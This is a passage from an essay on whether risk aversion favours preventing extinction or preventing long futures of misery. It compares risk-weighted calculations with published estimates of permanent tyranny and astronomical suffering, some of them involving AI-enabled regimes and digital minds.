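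| When this must be the better choice at any level of risk aversion | Background uncertainty needed (95% range, in years of wonderful life) |
|---|---|
| Preventing extinction, instead of doing nothing | ±6.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Cutting extinction risk by 1%, instead of cutting the risk of long misery by 1% | ±3 × 10²² |
| The same choice, if the risk of extinction is one in six | ±1.1 × 10¹⁹ |

Everyone who has ever lived adds up to only a few trillion years of life, so uncertainty this large would have to come from animals or from life elsewhere in the universe. If it exists, it undermines the claim that survival is a bad bet. It does much less to weaken the case for reducing the risk of misery first, because with Pettigrew's figures this has almost the same expected value as reducing the risk of extinction. A risk-averse donor could still prefer to reduce the risk of misery unless the background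 were thousands of times more uncertain. But if the risk of extinction is one in six, much less background uncertainty would be enough to reverse that preference, because reducing the risk of extinction then has about twenty times the expected value.

All these results require the background to be independent of the gamble, which is doubtful here. Nobody knows how much simple minds can suffer, or whether intelligent species tend to build good societies, and the answers would affect the value of humanity's future and of the rest of the universe in the same direction. The argument is therefore much more secure for an ordinary charitable gift than for the fate of civilisation.

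### Risk-averse on one's own account

The objections about other people's attitudes don't affect a donor who is personally risk-averse about total welfare. The weaker of Pettigrew's two arguments concerns such a donor, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that a person might simply be risk-averse in this way.

If REU is right, risk neutrality is one attitude to risk among others. A donor has to use some attitude, even if it seems wrong that the fate of billions should depend on their temperament. Buchak thinks there is little hope that everyone will adopt the same attitude, even if they come to agree on the probabilities and on what is good. Someone who finds this intolerable has a reason to accept expected utility, under which people who agree on those two things should also agree on what to choose.

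A risk-averse donor also needs to know how risk-averse they are, and everyday choices are a poor guide to that. On its own, an even chance of saving 100 people is worth less to someone with k = 1.5 than saving 36 for certain. But nobody knows to within a few hundred how many other people will die this year. If that number is independent of the choice and uncertain by more than about 250 either way, the gamble stochastically dominates saving 36 for certain, so REU requires it.

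*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) extends this point to money. Many people refuse a gamble with an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. Given plausible background risk, a theory that respects stochastic dominance and takes that risk into account cannot endorse their refusal. People who refuse are probably considering each gamble in isolation, so their caution is weak evidence that they would be cautious about total welfare, which is the attitude that matters for extinction.

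How much attitudes to risk matter depends on the probabilities. Suppose a foundation has two trustees, one risk-neutral and the other risk-averse, with k = 1.5. If they accepted Pettigrew's figures, the risk-neutral trustee would be almost indifferent between cutting the risk of misery and cutting the risk of extinction, so the two could agree to cut the risk of misery. If they put the risk of extinction at one in six, they would disagree.

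## How likely and how bad futures worse than extinction are

Pettigrew assumed a one-in-ten-million chance of a long miserable future without trying to estimate it. Other writers' estimates of the chance of lasting tyranny or astronomical suffering are thousands of times higher. But most of these writers mean something shorter or milder than a billion years of misery, so their numbers cannot simply replace his.

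### Published estimates

The best-known figure comes from Bryan Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. According to his account on Econlib, he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century. Caplan admits to "complexity and guesswork" and says he has never lost sleep over the danger.

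80,000 Hours estimates a 0.3% chance, or about one in 330, that a leader or group will establish permanent rule in roughly the next century. It multiplies three guesses: a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. Splitting the question up makes disagreements easier to locate, but it adds no evidence, and errors compound. If each guess were 50% higher, the result would be about 1%, and if each were 50% lower, it would be 0.04%. The 5% is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate already assumes that people will work hard on the problem.

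Toby Ord's estimate of one in six covers every kind of existential catastrophe over the next century, including an unrecoverable dystopia, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). It is often misread as the probability of extinction alone. Pettigrew used it that way, and calculations that do so exaggerate the risk of extinction that Ord had in mind. The largest risk in Ord's estimate, a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI, also need not involve the extinction of intelligent life.

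The newest figures concern the early stages of tyranny. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey asked a panel of experts how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia are now, and the median expert expected little change. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them, and a 5% chance that at least three will. The panel also gave a 10% chance that, with rapid progress, AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Neither forecast covers whether the result would be permanent.

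| Source | Event | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan on Econlib | A totalitarian world government arises within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 | 5% | Personal judgment |
| 80,000 Hours | Someone entrenches a totalitarian regime in roughly the next century | 0.3% | Product of three guesses |
| Baumann | An s-risk | 0.1% or more | Personal judgment |
| Ord | Any existential catastrophe in the next century | About 17% | Personal judgment |
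| Forecasting Research Institute | At least two more of the ten largest economies are authoritarian by 2040, given rapid AI progress | About 25% | Median of an expert panel |
| Pettigrew | A billion years of misery for nearly everyone | 0.00001% | Assumption |

All of these numbers are based on judgment. No tyranny has ruled the whole world or kept an oppressive system unchanged for much more than a century, so there is no historical record from which to calculate a rate. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) similarly finds little empirical evidence for estimating the probability of AI catastrophes, and recommends that policymakers use other ways of describing uncertainty alongside probabilities.

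If 80,000 Hours is right about tyranny, and tyranny is the only route to a long miserable future, then Pettigrew's figure of one in ten million implies that about one successful tyranny in 31,000 leads to a billion years of near-universal suffering. Someone who thinks that one in a hundred successful tyrannies would last that long, and that one in a hundred of those would keep nearly everyone in torment, should put the probability at about three times Pettigrew's figure. Reasonable guesses could differ from these by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

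Most of the estimates also cover only a century or so, although Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that such threats may return. A constant 0.3% risk per century would make permanent tyranny more likely than not within about 22,000 years. But 80,000 Hours links most of the danger to the arrival of advanced AI, and a free society that survived that period might make its own institutions just as durable.

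### Routes that need no permanent tyrant

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-negligible* argues that astronomical suffering could come about in many independent ways, so its total probability may matter even if each way is unlikely. Five independent routes with a probability of one in 10,000 each would give a total of about one in 2,000. The argument is sound for independent routes, but several of these routes depend on the same assumptions, such as that machines can be conscious, and would all be ruled out if that assumption were false.

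An economy could produce suffering as a by-product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which trillions of artificial minds work under terrible conditions because the most efficient design involves suffering. It also describes researchers accidentally creating suffering minds while testing theories of consciousness. Factory farming shows that an industry can grow very large while its methods hurt the animals it uses. Yet the most efficient worker may feel nothing. Nick Bostrom has imagined a highly advanced society with no conscious beings. It might arise partly because giving a machine an explicit goal could be more efficient than steering it by pleasure and pain. Judged by total welfare, such a world would be as bad as extinction but no worse.

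Indifference becomes more dangerous as the neglected beings grow in number. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin discuss how digital minds could quickly come to vastly outnumber humans. Electronic circuits are also so much faster than brains that a digital mind might live through many lifetimes in a few hours. If nobody cared how these minds fared, their suffering could soon exceed everything animals and humans have endured. But greater numbers and speed would multiply happiness just as much. People bred farm animals from species that had already evolved to find certain things painful, whereas the designers of a digital mind might be able to choose what it finds unpleasant, if they understand it well enough and care to try. The precedent of farming is therefore more a reason to worry about designers' motives than about what they will be able to do.

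One person with enough power could be enough to bring about a deliberately cruel future. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi say that a permanent dictator's society could be anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted. They expect far fewer people to try to maximise the bad than the good, but they don't assume that nobody would. Someone trying to cause suffering would presumably produce much more of it from the same resources than someone who merely ignored it. So cruelty could be the least likely of these routes and still account for much of the expected harm.

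Conflict could also lead to suffering that neither side wants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that advanced AI might let countries make irrevocable commitments, for example to retaliate against an attack even when retaliation hurts them too. A threat that can't be withdrawn is more frightening, but if the other side refuses to give in, whoever made it has to carry it out, even if this makes conscious beings suffer and benefits no one. Binding commitments could also help keep the peace, since rivals could sign a treaty that neither could break. Most wars also end, and a conflict would make the whole future worse than extinction only if it, or something it left behind, lasted a very long time.

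### How a tyranny might last

Permanent tyranny has the most detailed case behind it, because there is a record of how earlier tyrannies ended. 80,000 Hours lists Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, the Empire of Japan and the Khmer Rouge among the regimes that rivals defeated in war. A state with far better AI than its rivals might conquer them, or threaten them until they gave up control of their critical systems, and then watch every remaining group for signs of technological progress.

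A totalitarian world government might arise without a war. On Econlib, Caplan says he particularly fears that exaggerated warnings of global catastrophe will persuade countries to unite under one government, which then turns totalitarian. 80,000 Hours compares this to totalitarian parties taking over democracies from within. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a world government's constitution could last an extremely long time if there were no rival states and AI helped preserve it.

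The next obstacle is revolt, which depends on police and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that they restrain a government in two ways. They may overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it harms too many of the communities they come from. Individuals and whole units can also refuse orders. Machines that did the same work would remove both restraints, and surveillance might let the state stop unrest before it put any pressure on the rulers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI systems that strengthen authoritarian control share the same features in democracies and autocracies, including heavy reliance on automation, centralised data and weak oversight. These features do not depend on very accurate or advanced systems.

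That leaves the ruler's death, which no dictator has avoided. 80,000 Hours reports that several Chinese emperors took immortality elixirs, some of which probably contained poisons such as lead, and that Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions of dollars of state money on life extension, which reportedly produced a yogurt drink.

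Successors often soften a regime after its ruler dies. Caplan notes in *What the Future Holds* (Bet On It) that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. If an AI carried on a dead ruler's policies, the regime might permanently stay as harsh as it was in its worst years.

A terrible society might not need a ruler. The writer Scott Alexander imagines one in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who disobeys either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but nobody can safely be the first to stop.

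### What could still end it

AI could also make a ruler less secure. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which someone who gains control of a superintelligent system uses it to subvert all existing authority at once. An engineer or a foreign hacker might do this with a backdoor. Such a coup would end the tyranny only if the new ruler were willing to give up power, though each further coup would be another chance of that.

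*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that, in the long run, AI will make authoritarian states less secure. The technology crosses borders, and police cannot intimidate an AI agent into confessing. If AI takes over much of the work, the state will also have many redundant and disaffected citizens. Neither point is very reassuring. AI systems that no government can control are dangerous. Disaffected citizens can bring down a regime only if they can still threaten it, and automated police are meant to prevent that.

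The stronger reasons for doubt apply before a regime has secured itself. A would-be dictator has to keep a lead over every rival, avoid betrayal and solve hard technical problems while most of the world has reason to resist. 80,000 Hours also mentions that new technology could help resistance movements share information.

A regime with a 7% risk of collapse in every century has an even chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, it must keep that risk below about one in 14 million per century. If ten billion people lived in torment for a thousand years before their regime fell, the total suffering would be a millionth of that in Pettigrew's long miserable future, and something better might follow. Much of Caplan's 5% could therefore consist of tyrannies that are horrifying but too short to support the argument from risk aversion. However, this calculation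 assumes a constant risk. A regime run by a system that never changes might become almost impossible to overthrow once it had survived its first few centuries, so a small share of tyrannies could last indefinitely even if most collapsed early.

### Whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction

80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* reports that the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, and that totalitarian states killed perhaps more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. These death tolls don't settle whether such a regime is worse than extinction in terms of total welfare, because that depends on whether the survivors' lives are, on balance, worth living.

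In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, those that a few people force on the rest, and those that most people want although they contain little of value. A world of little or no value is roughly as bad as extinction, so not every dystopia in this category is worse than extinction.

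Suppose a regime keeps some of its people in torment as bad as the best life is good, while everyone else has a life one tenth as good as the best. Total wellbeing is positive as long as fewer than about 9% of people are in torment. A regime that tormented 5% of humanity forever would be monstrous, yet by this measure it would be better than an empty world. Someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness would put the threshold at about 1%, but risk aversion does not change it.

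Many people will take this as a reason to reject total welfare as the measure. Freedom, justice and the chance of something better may matter in themselves, and someone who thinks a society without them is worse than nothing will rank most permanent tyrannies below extinction. But that person disagrees with Pettigrew about what is good, not only about risk.

It is hard to predict how harsh a secure regime would be. Rulers have often used terror to keep power, so one who could not be overthrown might have little use for it. Past regimes also tended to soften, but mostly when their leaders changed, which AI might prevent. If a regime had a large digital workforce, its treatment of those workers could matter more than anything it did to its human subjects.

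Whether risk aversion favors preventing permanent tyranny over preventing extinction depends on how bad the tyranny would be. If the two are equally bad, reducing the probability of either by one percentage point is worth the same, however risk-averse the donor is. With 80,000 Hours' 0.3% for tyranny and Pettigrew's 1% for extinction, a 1% proportional cut in extinction risk would then be worth about three times as much as the same cut in the risk of tyranny. If the typical tyranny is better than extinction, preventing it is still worthwhile, but doing so improves a mediocre future, which risk aversion makes less urgent. The argument for putting the worst futures first therefore applies only to regimes harsh enough to be worse than extinction, and nobody has estimated what share of tyrannies those would be.

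### If misery is far less likely

One reader of the online version of Pettigrew's argument doubted that the probability of a long miserable future could be as high as one in ten million. The reader suggested that people whose lives are unbearable might end them unless the regime had total control, and asked why a regime with that much control wouldn't make its subjects blissful instead. The reader also asked what would happen if the probability were a thousand to a million times lower.

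Pettigrew replied that people very often go on living when their lives are no longer worth living, because they hope things will improve, feel obliged to others or have a strong instinct to survive. He added that greater risk aversion makes extinction preferable at lower probabilities of misery.

His point about survival is convincing, and it applies even more strongly to digital minds, which might be unable to end their own existence. But it does not explain why a ruler with total control would keep people miserable. Most likely, their suffering is useful, or the ruler does not care about it and making them happy would take some effort.

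His point about risk aversion has a limit. With his figures, greater risk aversion lowers the probability of misery at which extinction becomes preferable, but only to about one in a hundred million, after which it barely falls. By then the happy future counts for very little, but the middling future still has a 99% probability, and risk aversion hardly discounts something so likely. At a probability of one in ten billion, the least extreme change the reader asked about, preventing extinction would be worse only for someone with a k of about 460, far beyond Buchak's limit.

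The same change affects the choice between cutting the risk of extinction and cutting the risk of misery, each by 1% of its present size. The next table repeats the earlier comparison, which is not Pettigrew's own, with the chance of long misery set at one in ten billion and his other figures unchanged. The values are in millions of units.

| k | 1% cut in extinction risk | 1% cut in the risk of long misery | Ratio |
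|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,111 | 10 | About 1,000 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 1,224 | 12 | About 100 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 63 | 15 | About 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 20 | Roughly equal |
| 2.5 | 24.4 | 25 | Roughly equal |

Preventing extinction is now the better choice for any donor who is not strongly risk-averse, and it is never clearly worse within Buchak's limit. The tie in the table's last row depends on Pettigrew's very low value for the middling future, which supplies almost all the benefit of preventing extinction at k = 2. With the value of 10¹³ from his earlier paper, preventing extinction would be about a hundred times better even in that row.

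The worst lives may be worse than Pettigrew assumes, which would strengthen the case for reducing the risk of misery. MacAskill and Assadi observe in *Beyond Existential Risk* that it is much easier to cause a person terrible pain than rapturous joy. They explain that an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but cannot gain as much in that time, so pain evolved to be the stronger signal. Beings designed differently might have joys as great as their pains. If the worst human lives are ten times as bad as the best are good, then at k = 1.5 cutting the risk of misery is again the better choice, by about 2.4 to 1, even at a probability of one in ten billion.

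Cutting the risk of misery is better than cutting the risk of extinction if the probability of misery is above a threshold, which depends on how likely a wonderful future is. The next table gives this threshold for a 1% risk of extinction, using Pettigrew's values for each outcome.

| Chance of the long happy future | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2.4 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
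| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 10,000 |

For someone as pessimistic as Pettigrew about the happy future, even a remote chance of misery is reason enough to work on preventing it. Someone who gives humanity a one-in-ten chance of a wonderful future would need the chance of misery to be much higher. For that person, 80,000 Hours' estimate of the chance of tyranny would be high enough at k = 1.5 only if at least a tenth of such regimes were as bad as the wonderful future is good, and as large and long-lasting. At k = 2, about one in thirty would be enough. Anyone who thinks most entrenched regimes would collapse within a few thousand years, or would leave most of their subjects with lives worth living, should doubt that the share is even one in thirty.
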